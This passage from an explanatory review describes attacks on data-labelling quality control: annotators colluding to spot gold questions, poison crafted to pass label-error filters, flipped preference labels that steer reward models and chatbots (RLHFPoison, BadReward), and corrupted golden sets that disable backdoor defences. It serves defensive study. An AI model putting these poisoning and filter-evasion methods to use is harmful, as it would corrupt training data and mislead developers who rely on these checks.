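| Judgements | 29,594 | 76,183 |
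| Annotators | 336 | 230 |
| Different questions | 2,700 | 13,371 |
| Share that were gold | 12.4%, also cut to 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Answers per ordinary question | 10, also cut to 4 | 5 |
| Average accuracy on gold | Above 70% throughout | Above 70% throughout, with a drop of about 4% |
| Time per page after the warm-up | As little as a fifth of the original | About half of the original |

Checco and colleagues chose the first job because it was difficult to attack. The totals imply that each gold question appeared about 18 times on average, compared with 10 for an ordinary question, so the two sets of counts overlapped. They then removed some gold questions, some answers or both to imitate a more typical job. Time fell to a fifth when the number of gold questions or the number of answers was low. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2019), in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, estimated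 the gain at up to five times the normal hourly wage.

At that speed, an annotator who attends only to the gold question and one other on a page of ten is guessing at the other eight. But the gold scores are averages, so a score above 70% doesn't mean that every annotator passed.

The simulations also assume that the whole workforce colludes. With fewer colluders, the counts build up more slowly. Checco and colleagues reason that if 10% of annotators take part, they will know only as much by the end of the job as a fully colluding workforce would know a tenth of the way through. In the first job, the time saved at that point was negligible.

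That 10% result would not hold for every job, because the attack depends on how many reports each gold question receives. In the example with 667 annotators, 10% is 67 people. By the time the last one arrived, the other 66 would have reported about 95% of the gold questions at least four times. Early members would gain almost nothing, but they would have more time to benefit if the requester kept the same golden set for a larger job or for the next one.

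It is also unclear whether annotators would join in. Checco and colleagues published the plug-in's core code but left it to later research to find out whether people would use it. At least one forum for annotators, MTurk Crowd, discourages this kind of sharing and tells members in its *Guidelines* to keep qualification tests and known answers confidential. Someone with many accounts, however, doesn't need other annotators to cooperate.

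### What people did with the warnings

In the simulations, annotators neglect every question that the plug-in does not flag. Checco and colleagues recruited 244 people from 46 countries to see whether real annotators would do the same. The participants had to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit or neither. Each page had five questions, one of which was a gold question.

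One group worked without the plug-in, while a second saw a warning on every gold question. For a third group, the plug-in marked one third of the gold questions with high confidence and one third with low confidence, and left the rest unmarked. The researchers controlled the warnings, so the experiment tested how people react to a gold detector, not how well the detector works.

People whose plug-in flagged every gold question spent more time on those questions, but about the same time on the job overall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for people without the plug-in. They were also more accurate on ordinary questions, scoring 92.3% compared with 63.6%, after the first three pages, which Checco and colleagues treated as a period of learning to trust the plug-in. The unreliable plug-in made no detectable difference to time or accuracy.

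Checco and colleagues suggest that people with the plug-in worked better because they were less anxious about hidden tests. But the group without it may have done unusually badly. Average accuracy on the ordinary questions was 89.7% in a pilot run. Over the whole experiment, it was 89.0% with perfect warnings, about the same as in the pilot, and 65.9% without the plug-in.

The setting also gave participants little reason to cheat. The requester had supplied the plug-in and told them what it did, so they may have assumed that someone was watching how they used it. Still, the experiment suggests that many ordinary annotators would use the warnings to protect their scores and keep working properly, which Checco and colleagues see as a fairer balance of power between annotators and requesters. A saboteur could use the same warnings to answer the gold questions correctly and mislabel the rest.

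### Making gold questions harder to find

The obvious defence is a larger golden set, so that each gold question appears less often. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to labelling costs, assuming that annotators earn the minimum wage and gold questions cost more than four times as much to produce. In the first simulation, the larger set made the warm-up longer but did not stop annotators from cutting their time to a fifth when each ordinary question had only four answers.

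Collecting more answers to each ordinary question brings its answer count closer to that of a gold question. The requester must pay for every extra answer, though, and Checco and colleagues judged the benefit limited. Raising the number from four to ten, as in the simulation, would multiply the cost of labelling ordinary questions by two and a half.

Changing the order of the gold questions takes almost no effort, but it barely helped. Checco and colleagues reran the first simulation so that the platform always served the gold question that had appeared least often. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and time by seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. Rotation evens out the counts without lowering their average. If 667 annotators each need 11 tests from a set of 100, each question still appears about 73 times. A requester could instead show a few gold questions extremely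 often to cause errors in the program that separates the counts. Checco and colleagues did not test that idea, and annotators might notice the repeats.

Keeping annotators for longer works better, at least in theory, because most of the exposure in the example comes from the entrance quiz. If people stay for nine pages instead of one, each gold question appears about 14 times instead of 73. Annotators also tend to improve with practice. But *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* warns that relying on fewer people makes their judgements less independent and can bias the dataset towards their habits. It would also give a saboteur among them a larger share of the labels.

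Generated gold questions could defeat the counting altogether if every one were new and had a fingerprint unlike the others. The program has to vary the whole question, because changing only a phone number would leave the rest matching. It also has to keep the answer certain and make the question look like real work, which takes more design effort. Platforms could also disguise the page by replacing text with images and hiding file names, so that every page has the same code. Checco and colleagues call this a powerful defence, but say that it would require major changes by the platform or a lot of work by the requester.

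The requester can also look for signs of the attack in how annotators behave. An annotator who spends 30 seconds on each gold question and three seconds on each of the others is probably recognising the gold questions. But honest annotators also slow down when they suspect a test, and some work fast, so a strict rule based on timing would punish them too. Attackers can hide the difference by working on several tasks at once, so that each page stays open for a normal length of time.

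Comparing annotators' answers could expose someone who is accurate on gold questions but agrees with nobody on the rest. This check works best against people who guess. If a group that can identify the gold questions agrees to choose the first option on all the others, its members will match each other perfectly on those and form a voting bloc with good gold scores.

### Showing the gold openly

Some requesters use visible gold. After an annotator answers a test question, they reveal that it was a test and give the right answer. A requester worried about attackers would normally keep this information secret. In *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, a forum thread that Scott C (2009) started after the Time poll, the reCAPTCHA team advised poll organisers to pretend to accept suspicious votes and remove them later, so that attackers would not learn how the filters worked.

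The case for visible gold is that many bad labels come from people who misunderstood the task. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in an image. The 140 images contained between one and 14 faces each, and label quality fell as the number of faces rose. They measured quality by dividing the area shared by the annotator's box and the correct box by the total area the two cover, and they scored a missed face as zero.

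Without feedback, annotators averaged 73.7 out of 100. Paying more for images with more faces lowered the average to 69.1, and offering a bonus afterwards lowered it to 59.5. Splitting the images into smaller jobs did not help either. With visible gold, annotators got one test for every four other images, and after each test they saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a score for each. This raised the average to 75.5.

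Hettiachchi and colleagues then built a stricter version, which averaged 79.3. It tested annotators often at the start and less often later. It also displayed a running score, paid bonuses for good work and gave anyone who failed a test another one immediately. Three failures in a row could get an annotator blocked. Because so much changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. Periodic tests did keep quality steady over time, while it declined among annotators tested only at the beginning.

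All these annotators came from a pool that Amazon had already screened, and the researchers chose it partly to exclude people who would deliberately submit bad work. The result is therefore good evidence that feedback helps cooperative annotators, but weak evidence about saboteurs. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that visible gold makes it easy for people to flag test questions through a shared plug-in. Attackers would no longer have to use counts to infer which questions are gold, because a single report would identify a gold question and could include its answer. The timing might also help them, because in the stricter version someone who has just failed a test can expect the next image to be another test.

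Visible gold lets annotators challenge a wrong answer in the key, which they can't do if they never learn which questions were tests. A requester could use visible gold for training and keep a separate hidden set for deciding whose labels to accept. Attackers could still find the hidden questions by counting, and the requester would have to pay experts for both sets.

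## Slipping wrong labels past automatic filters, 2018 to 2026

Unlike gold questions and agreement checks, an automatic filter doesn't need people to supply extra labels, so a requester can run it over a whole dataset. The requester can then delete the labels it flags or send them to a person for review.

### How a filter picks its suspects

Most filters first turn each example into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears in an email. The numbers work like coordinates, so similar examples lie close together. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that use these numbers in different ways.

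| Filter | Removes examples that |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | lie far from the average of all examples with the same label |
| Distance along one line | lie far from that average in the direction that separates the two classes |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Main patterns | don't fit the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data |
| Training loss | have labels that a model trained on the whole dataset fits badly |

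Loss is a model's penalty for a poor prediction. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. A label given a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05, and one given 5% has a loss of about 3. Models tend to learn common patterns before they memorise odd cases, so wrong labels often have a high loss early in training. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that averaging a model's predictions over all of training usually exposes wrong labels better than using only its final predictions.

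### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used method for comparing the given labels with a model's confident predictions. The requester splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict labels for the part left out. The requester repeats this until every example has a prediction.

Models are often more confident about some classes than others, so each class gets its own threshold. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ across all the examples labelled $j$:

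$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$, and $\hat p(j;x)$ is the predicted probability that example $x$ belongs to class $j$. If an example reaches the threshold for a class other than its given one, the program counts it as a probable error. If it reaches several thresholds, the program picks the most probable of those classes. On ImageNet, this method gave an estimate of 645 missile pictures labelled with the broader term "projectile".

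Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. Under this assumption, annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every leopard has the same chance of being mislabeled as a jaguar. This is a reasonable approximation for many honest mistakes, but it fails when an adversary chooses which items to mislabel.

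Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 harmless ones, and 100 of the spam emails are labelled "harmless". These errors could be random, or an annotator could have mislabelled all 100 emails from one scammer, whose wording the model can recognise. For simplicity, assume the model's probabilities exactly match how often each kind of email is labelled "spam".

| | Random errors | One scammer's emails |
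|---|---|---|
| Share of spam labelled "harmless" | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of spam for the mislabelled emails | 0.9 | 0 |
| Threshold for spam | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Errors flagged | 100 | 0 |

With random errors, the model can't distinguish the mislabelled spam from the rest. Because 90% of the spam is labelled correctly, the model gives all of it a 0.9 probability of being spam, which is enough to flag every error. In the scammer's case, every similar email in the training data is labelled "harmless", so the model predicts that label with complete confidence. The class-level error rate is 10% in both cases.

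Honest labels on some of the scammer's emails might not help. If honest annotators label 40 of the 100 correctly, the model gives each email a 0.4 probability of being spam and a 0.6 probability of being harmless. Both probabilities are below their thresholds of about 0.97, so confident learning flags none of the emails. A simpler filter that flags any label other than the model's most probable one would flag the 40 correct labels and keep the 60 false ones.

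The attack depends on the model being able to distinguish the scammer's emails from other spam. If it couldn't, the filter would flag them as it flags random errors, but the false labels would also do little to make the finished model let that scammer through. The errors that teach a model the wrong rule are therefore often the ones that a filter built on a similar model will miss.

### Poison built to satisfy the filters

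Before 2018, many data poisoning attacks were designed without filters in mind. Koh and colleagues found that their five filters stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed attacks that got past the filters by treating the filters' rules as constraints.

The attacker could add examples equal to 3% of the clean training data, or about 124 emails for the Enron spam dataset, which had 4,137 training emails. The defender ran one of the filters, removed the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. This removed more examples than the attacker had added, but the share of test emails the classifier got wrong still rose from 3% to 24% on Enron. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, the share rose from 12% to 29%.

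The attacker's problem can be written as

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|=0.03\,|D_c|,\quad D_p\subseteq F$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison and $F$ is the region that the filter accepts. $L$ is the loss on the test data, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the classifier that results from training on the clean and poisoned data together. In words, the attacker looks for the most harmful examples that the filter would still keep.

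The two filters that measure distance from a class average change little under attack, because 3% of the data barely moves the average. The attacker can therefore work out in advance which region they will accept and place the poison inside it.

The other three filters are more affected by small groups of examples, so the attacker puts the poison in tight clusters. Each poisoned example then has close neighbours. A cluster can also become one of the main patterns in the data, and the model is more likely to fit it than a single odd example, which lowers the loss on the poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of classifier they studied and when the region of examples the filters accept is fixed, two distinct poisoned examples, one per class and copied many times, can be as effective as any more varied set. A defender could delete exact copies, but the attacker can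 vary them slightly.

One of the attacks controls training loss more directly. The attacker first picks a decoy, a set of model parameters that fits the training data well but does badly on the test data. The attacker then searches for poisoned examples that would lead training to the decoy and that each have a low loss under it. By the time the defender looks for badly fitted examples, the model has already learned to fit the poisoned ones.

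These results come from a setting that favours the attacker, who knows the clean data, the test data and the training method. The attacker also creates new examples, which a data supplier could do but an ordinary annotator could not, because annotators only label the items in their queue. In the text datasets, a poisoned example was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person might have spotted it.

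### Keeping track of who labelled what

*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) studied attackers who change only the labels. These malicious labellers work out the most likely answer and submit the second most likely, so a handwritten 4 might become a 9. Such mistakes look more natural than random ones.

The tests used two sets of digit images, one handwritten and one of house numbers, with neural networks as the labellers. Each image got only one label, so an ordinary agreement check was impossible. In a flooding attack on the handwritten digits, nine honest labellers gave 1,000 labels each while one attacker gave up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. Three leading methods for training on faulty labels failed as the attacker's share grew. All three pooled the labels and ignored who had supplied each one.

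Dawson and Polikar proposed a defence in three stages:

1. Train a separate model to imitate each labeller, using that person's labels and everyone else's images without their labels.
2. Have each model label the images its labeller never saw. Every image now has one answer per labeller, and a program combines them into a single label.
3. Train the final classifier with a method designed for honest mistakes, since some of those will remain.

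The defence held up well against flooding, because a labeller who supplies 84% of the labels still has only one imitator among ten and so gets no extra votes. It also tolerated more separate attackers than the other methods, but it failed when attackers made up an extreme share of the labellers.

In the spam example, this approach might catch the annotator who mislabelled one scammer's emails, because models of the other annotators could outvote that person's model. Dawson and Polikar tested it only against attackers who tried to mislabel everything, and they are easier to tell from honest labellers than a selective attacker is. The defence also relies on each account belonging to a different person. Someone who splits 49,000 labels among 40 accounts would have 40 models against nine models of honest annotators.

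Requesters can't use any of this unless they record who supplied each label. They also need enough labels from each person to train a model, and those are hard to collect on platforms where many people do a few tasks and leave.

### Flipping a few preferences

Annotators compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. People can reasonably disagree about which reply is better, so an unusual label is weak evidence of an attack.

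Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested an attacker who can flip some preference labels but can't change the replies. The attacker picks a target reply and wants the reward model to score it above the alternatives. A simple way is to find comparisons in which a similar reply lost and flip their labels.

On a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels (about 90) gave the attack a 100% success rate, even though the target was the reply that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest. The poisoned reward model's overall accuracy barely changed. In another test, with a randomly chosen target, the finished chatbot picked the target reply 93% of the time after the attacker flipped 1% of the labels, compared with less than 1% of the time without an attack.

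Wu and colleagues tried three defences on the safety data at the 0.3% level:

- A spectral filter, which removes examples that stand out from the main patterns in the data.
- A loss filter, which removed one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped. A real requester wouldn't know that number.
- ALIBI, which adds random noise to the labels during training to limit the influence of any one of them, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

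None of them made a significant difference. A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, required too much computing to run on a language model.

The 0.3% figure is the most extreme result in the study, and it comes from a single run. The dataset contained many nearly identical replies, so a few flips could cover most of the comparisons that mattered. Attacks were weaker elsewhere. In Atari games, flipping 5% of the labels gave a success rate of just under 50%. ALIBI also helped in some other settings. When 10% of the product review labels were flipped, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a target and about 40% for attacks that demoted one.

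An annotator may also have trouble reaching the right comparisons. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the larger collection behind their safety data, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. But if the requester assigned comparisons randomly and equally, those four would receive only about five of the 90 that the attack flips. An insider who can edit the finished dataset can reach all 90. Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison, which would reduce the influence of a few malicious annotators but would not stop a large bloc.

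An attacker can also choose flips that a loss filter is unlikely to catch. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which take more computation to produce. They looked for comparisons in which the shorter reply had won, kept those in which a clean reward model gave the two replies similar scores, and flipped the ones with the biggest difference in length. They flipped 5% of the labels.

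Similar scores matter because of how the loss works. If the preferred reply scores $r_w$ and the other scores $r_l$, the loss on that comparison is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

When the scores differ by 3, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.05, so the comparison stands out. When they differ by 0.1, flipping it raises the loss only from 0.64 to 0.74, well within the range that honest disagreement produces.

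The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73.10% of the test questions. Removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss lowered this to 65.31% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.90% to 11.96%, compared with 7.41% for the clean chatbot. The filter may have removed correct but unusual safety labels while keeping many of the flipped labels, although Wang and colleagues didn't report which comparisons it removed.

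### When every label is right

Every attack described so far except Koh's leaves at least some wrong labels for a careful reviewer to find, and Koh's examples might look odd. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadReward that avoids both problems. It targets programs that generate images from text, which developers also train on human preferences.

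Suppose an attacker wants requests for a picture of a CEO to produce bald men. They start with a good picture of a CEO with hair, a worse one, and a picture of a bald CEO. They make tiny changes to the good picture and submit it for labelling alongside the worse one. Honest annotators correctly prefer the better picture.

The changes exploit the encoder, the part of the system that turns an image into numbers describing its content. Many developers use a public encoder and leave it unchanged during training, so an attacker can study it. The attacker solves

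$$\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $x_b$ is the good picture and $x_t$ is the picture of the bald CEO. The limit $\epsilon$ was 8/255, so each colour value could move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the result looks like the original picture. To the encoder, it resembles the bald CEO, and training links that resemblance to a high score.

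Poisoning 2% of the preference data used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised the share of its CEO pictures showing a bald person from about 9% to between 65% and 92%, depending on the training method. The attack failed to make the same generator draw cats in a flat, anime style, probably because the generator rarely draws cats that way.

Duan and colleagues argue that their poisoned picture pairs pass known-answer checks "by construction". They didn't test this on a labelling platform, but their reasoning about the annotators is sound. Known-answer checks test whether annotators choose the better picture, and the annotators who label the poisoned pairs do choose it. Other annotators would mostly agree with them, and an expert who added a poisoned pair to the known-answer set would probably record the same answer.

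A small blind study supports the claim that people don't notice the changes. Three annotators judged each of 120 poisoned pairs, and the altered picture won in 91.67% of them. As a group they flagged one pair as anomalous, although one annotator flagged nine.

A filter that examines the images could in principle do better, because the attack changes the pixels. Duan and colleagues tested six detectors. At a false alarm rate of 1% of clean pairs, every detector caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector caught 23.8%. In a dataset with 44,900 clean pairs and about 900 poisoned ones, it would raise about 2,460 alarms, of which about 214 would be real. Even this result may reflect differences between the programs that generated the clean and poisoned images.

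Label checks in general can establish only that a label suits its item, but a clean-label attack does its harm through the item. The requester therefore also has to control where the items come from. BadReward, for example, requires an attacker who can submit images and knows which encoder the developer uses, so an annotator who only judges images that the requester generated could not carry it out.

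### What filters still catch

Filters do much better against ordinary errors. Pickler and colleagues published a benchmark of label-error detectors in October 2025 that covers 17 scenarios, none of which includes an adversary. The scenarios include errors that the researchers added at random, errors that always turn one class into a particular other class, and errors already present in real datasets.

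The benchmark lets each detector flag as many labels as there are wrong ones, and assumes that a reviewer corrects every error flagged. The best detectors missed 5% to 7% of the artificial errors in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but 13% to 33% of the errors in real datasets. In one version of CIFAR-10 labeled by humans, about 40% of the labels were wrong. The best detector would have reduced that to about 5%, but the requester would have had to pay someone to review 40% of the images.

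Patterned errors were harder to find even without an attacker. One version of confident learning missed 9% of the errors on CIFAR-10 when they were random, but 33% when every mislabeled item in a given class got the same wrong label. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which holds in both cases. An adversary who chooses which individual items to mislabel can violate that assumption.

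Filters also make attacks harder. They stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, and they force a more careful attacker to learn about the data and give up some of the most damaging options. But a requester can't judge this protection from the overall error rate. A filter might remove nine-tenths of the honest errors in a dataset and none of the malicious flips. If the dataset started with 10% honest errors and 0.3% malicious flips, the total would fall from 10.3% to 1.3%, making the dataset much better for most purposes but leaving the attack intact.

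## Poisoning the golden set and other trusted references

Gold tests and some automatic filters depend on the requester having a few reliable answers. An attacker who can change those answers doesn't need to spot the gold questions or imitate good work. While a wrong label usually affects one training example, a wrong gold answer affects the score of every annotator who gets that question, and so helps decide whose labels the requester keeps.

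### How wrong answers get into the key

The simplest way to poison a golden set is through whoever writes the answer key, who may be just one person. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that about 25% of the papers it reviewed took their gold standard from a single expert. About 37% used several experts, and the rest either gave no number or had no expert standard. These were research projects, so commercial practice may differ. A data supplier has the same opportunity if the requester lets it write the gold questions or run the tests.

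An insider would target debatable questions, where they can defend a false answer as a judgement call. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists a sufficiently certain answer as one condition for a good golden question. That condition also protects the answer key, because a reviewer can easily spot a wrong answer to an obvious question.

Wrong answers in the key can also come from the crowd. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that requesters typically use crowdsourcing when reliable answers are hard to obtain, so it is tempting to build the key from votes. reCAPTCHA did this by using a word as a control once three people had agreed on it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) picked test questions for their main dataset on which at least 13 of 15 annotators had agreed. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the annotators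 are honest and work separately.

A voting bloc changes that. Suppose the requester promotes a two-answer item to gold only when five annotators, drawn at random from a large pool, all agree. Honest annotators are 90% accurate, and the bloc always votes for the wrong answer in one category. If the bloc makes up 20% of the pool, fewer than 1% of the promoted items in that category have the wrong answer. If it makes up 40%, each vote is wrong 46% of the time, and the share of wrong answers among the promoted items is

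$$\frac{0.46^5}{0.46^5+0.54^5}\approx 31\%$$

Requiring a unanimous vote therefore works well against the small bloc but poorly against the large one. The damage can also grow over time, because honest annotators lose marks for contradicting false answers in the key. If some of these annotators lose their jobs as a result, the bloc's share of the pool rises.

Generated gold questions repeat any mistake in the question they came from. If a program makes ten variants of each of 20 questions, one original with a wrong answer puts ten wrong answers into a 200-item answer key.

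### When AI suggests the answers

Experts can also write a skewed key without meaning to. A requester might save effort by having an AI model propose the answers and an expert check them. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, Schroeder and colleagues tested how such suggestions affected 410 annotators, who were crowdworkers and not experts.

In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

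The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when it saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when it did, depending on how the suggestions were presented. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the crowd's labels, its average F1 score rose from 0.47 without suggestions to 0.79 with them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, so the higher score came entirely from the change in the crowd's labels.

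The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts in the unassisted version and 19 in the version with plain-text suggestions.

The usual checks would have missed this. Annotators failed 11.6% of the test questions overall, with no significant difference between the groups. Agreement improved when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted, with all five annotators choosing 38% of those labels, up from 8%. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident, although they were no faster.

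The experiment shows that suggestions influenced people's labels, but nobody planted false suggestions, and the task was subjective enough that the unassisted labels were not clearly better. It also doesn't show whether people would accept suggestions that were plainly wrong. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to sway. An attacker who controlled the suggestions could still try to exploit the same tendency on debatable items. Requesters could reduce the risk by having experts write down their own answers before seeing the model's.

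### Twelve wrong answers out of 200

A few wrong answers in a golden set can reverse the result of a gold test if they are all in the category the attacker cares about. Suppose a golden set has 200 items with two possible answers each, and 20 of the items are in that category, such as messages from one scammer. Every annotator answers all 200, and the pass mark is 90%.

An honest annotator labels 95% of items correctly. A dishonest one deliberately mislabels every item in the target category but labels 95% of the rest correctly. With a correct answer key, the honest annotator scores 190 points on average, or 95%. The dishonest annotator scores zero on the 20 target items and averages 171 on the other 180, for a total of 85.5%.

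An insider now flips the key on $k$ of the target items. For each flip, the honest annotator loses 0.95 of a mark on average and gains 0.05 by making a mistake that matches the false answer. The dishonest annotator gains a full mark. Their average scores are

$$\text{honest}=\frac{190-0.9k}{200},\qquad \text{dishonest}=\frac{171+k}{200}$$

| Target answers flipped | Honest annotator | Dishonest annotator |
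|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| 9 | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 12 | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 95.5% |

Nine flips are enough to bring the dishonest annotator up to the pass mark. Twelve flips, or 6% of the key, also push the honest annotator below it. No other pass mark would solve the problem, because after more than ten flips the dishonest annotator scores higher on average than the honest one.

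Individual scores vary around these averages. With twelve flips, about 48% of honest annotators would pass, down from more than 99% when the key is correct. About 88% of dishonest annotators would pass, up from roughly one in 10,000.

The flips have to be in the target category. If the insider flipped twelve answers elsewhere, the honest annotator would still drop to 89.6%, but the dishonest one would drop to 80.1%. Random errors in the key lower everyone's score, so a requester might notice them when too many good annotators fail.

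Targeted flips leave evidence too. About 5% of honest annotators miss a question when the key is correct, but about 95% miss one when the key's answer is flipped. A requester who checks the results question by question would see twelve questions that almost every honest annotator gets wrong. The requester has to look early, though, because as honest annotators fail and leave, those who remain increasingly agree with the false answers, and the flipped questions no longer stand out.

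With visible gold, some annotators might object to the false answers, but others might trust the key and learn to give those answers in the rest of their work.

A second expert could also check part of the key. An expert who recognises every wrong answer and checks 20 of the 200 items at random has a 73% chance of finding at least one of the twelve. Checking 50 raises the chance to 97%. If the expert finds only one, it might look like an honest mistake, so the requester would need to check the rest of that category.

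### What happens when a trusted set is contaminated

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the golden set of a working annotation project, although AATMF's *Annotation Quality Attacks*, part of a threat catalogue, lists the attack. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related experiment by Entezami and colleagues, in which a compromised platform flipped people's preferences between chatbot replies whenever a question touched on the attacker's chosen topic. That attack changed the training labels but not the golden set.

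The closest evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, where many of the attacks are backdoors. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and usually changes their labels to a target class. The trained model works normally on ordinary images but assigns the target class to any image with the trigger. Many defences need a trusted set as a reference for what normal images look like.

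Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, revised in 2023, tested what happens to five defences when bad examples get into that set.

| Defence | Bad examples in the trusted set | Measure | With a clean set | With the bad examples | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 in 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
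| MNTD, which finds poisoned models | 10 in 1,000 | Ability to rank poisoned models above clean ones | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success, where lower is better | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success, where lower is better | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net, which trains on faulty labels | 20 in 100 | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

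The frequency detector failed after a single poisoned image. A gold test should be less fragile because it adds up marks across many items, so one wrong answer in a 200-item key changes an annotator's score by at most half a percentage point. The detector uses its trusted images to decide what counts as normal, so one poisoned image can affect every later decision. Its failure is a reason for caution about automatic filters that rely on trusted sets, but it doesn't show how a golden set would behave.

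### Why some methods fail suddenly

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both remove backdoors by putting a trigger on some of the trusted images, keeping the correct labels, and training the model further so that it stops associating the trigger with the target class. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the number of images that get the trigger. I-BAU adds it to fewer images, so a few poisoned images that still link the trigger to the target class can outweigh its corrections.

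The paper doesn't explain why the frequency detector failed. The poisoned image probably gives the detector an example of the attacker's trigger labeled as clean, so the detector accepts other images with that trigger.

MW-Net tolerated far more bad examples and still did better than no defence, but its task was easier in one respect. The attacker had assigned wrong labels at random, so the errors in the trusted set did not all favour the same wrong class, and 80 correct labels could probably outweigh 20 scattered errors. The table doesn't show how MW-Net would have done if all 20 errors had favoured one class.

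Averaging over many trusted examples also makes a method fail more gradually. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that uses this kind of averaging, though it checks inputs to a finished model rather than training labels. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model handles an input normally, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on trusted examples. The detector averages the correlations between the input's loss and the trusted examples' losses, and flags the input if the average is low.

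Keenan and colleagues then contaminated the trusted set with images carrying the attacker's trigger. They measured the chance that the detector ranked a random poisoned input as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance fell from 0.984 with a clean set to 0.979 with 1% contamination and 0.931 with 5%. A version that averaged within each class and kept only the highest class average fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because contamination in a single class could decide the score.

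Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. The contamination has to match the attack it is meant to hide, just as the insider in the 200-item example has to flip answers in the target category. These results come from one image dataset and one type of backdoor, so they don't show that averaging always gives this much protection.

New detectors still tend to start from clean references. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a method that uses 30 trusted images per class. The method tries to rebuild each training image's features, the numbers the model uses to represent it, from a mixture of trusted images of the same class. It then looks for groups of images whose features differ from the rebuilt versions in the same direction. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it caught 99.71% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 1.96%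 of clean ones.

Those figures depend on the references being clean. A poisoned reference could help the program rebuild other poisoned images, leaving a smaller difference to detect. The program also uses the references to set its threshold for suspicious images, so poisoned references could raise it.

### How well people can check a trusted set

An obvious defence is to have people inspect the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each of 16 attacks. Each expert received 1,000 small labelled images from CIFAR-10, 10% of which were poisoned, and decided whether each one was clean.

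They wrongly rejected 9.13% of the clean images. The number of poisoned images they missed depended on what the attacker had changed. The last column below uses these error rates to estimate how much poison would remain in the images they accepted.

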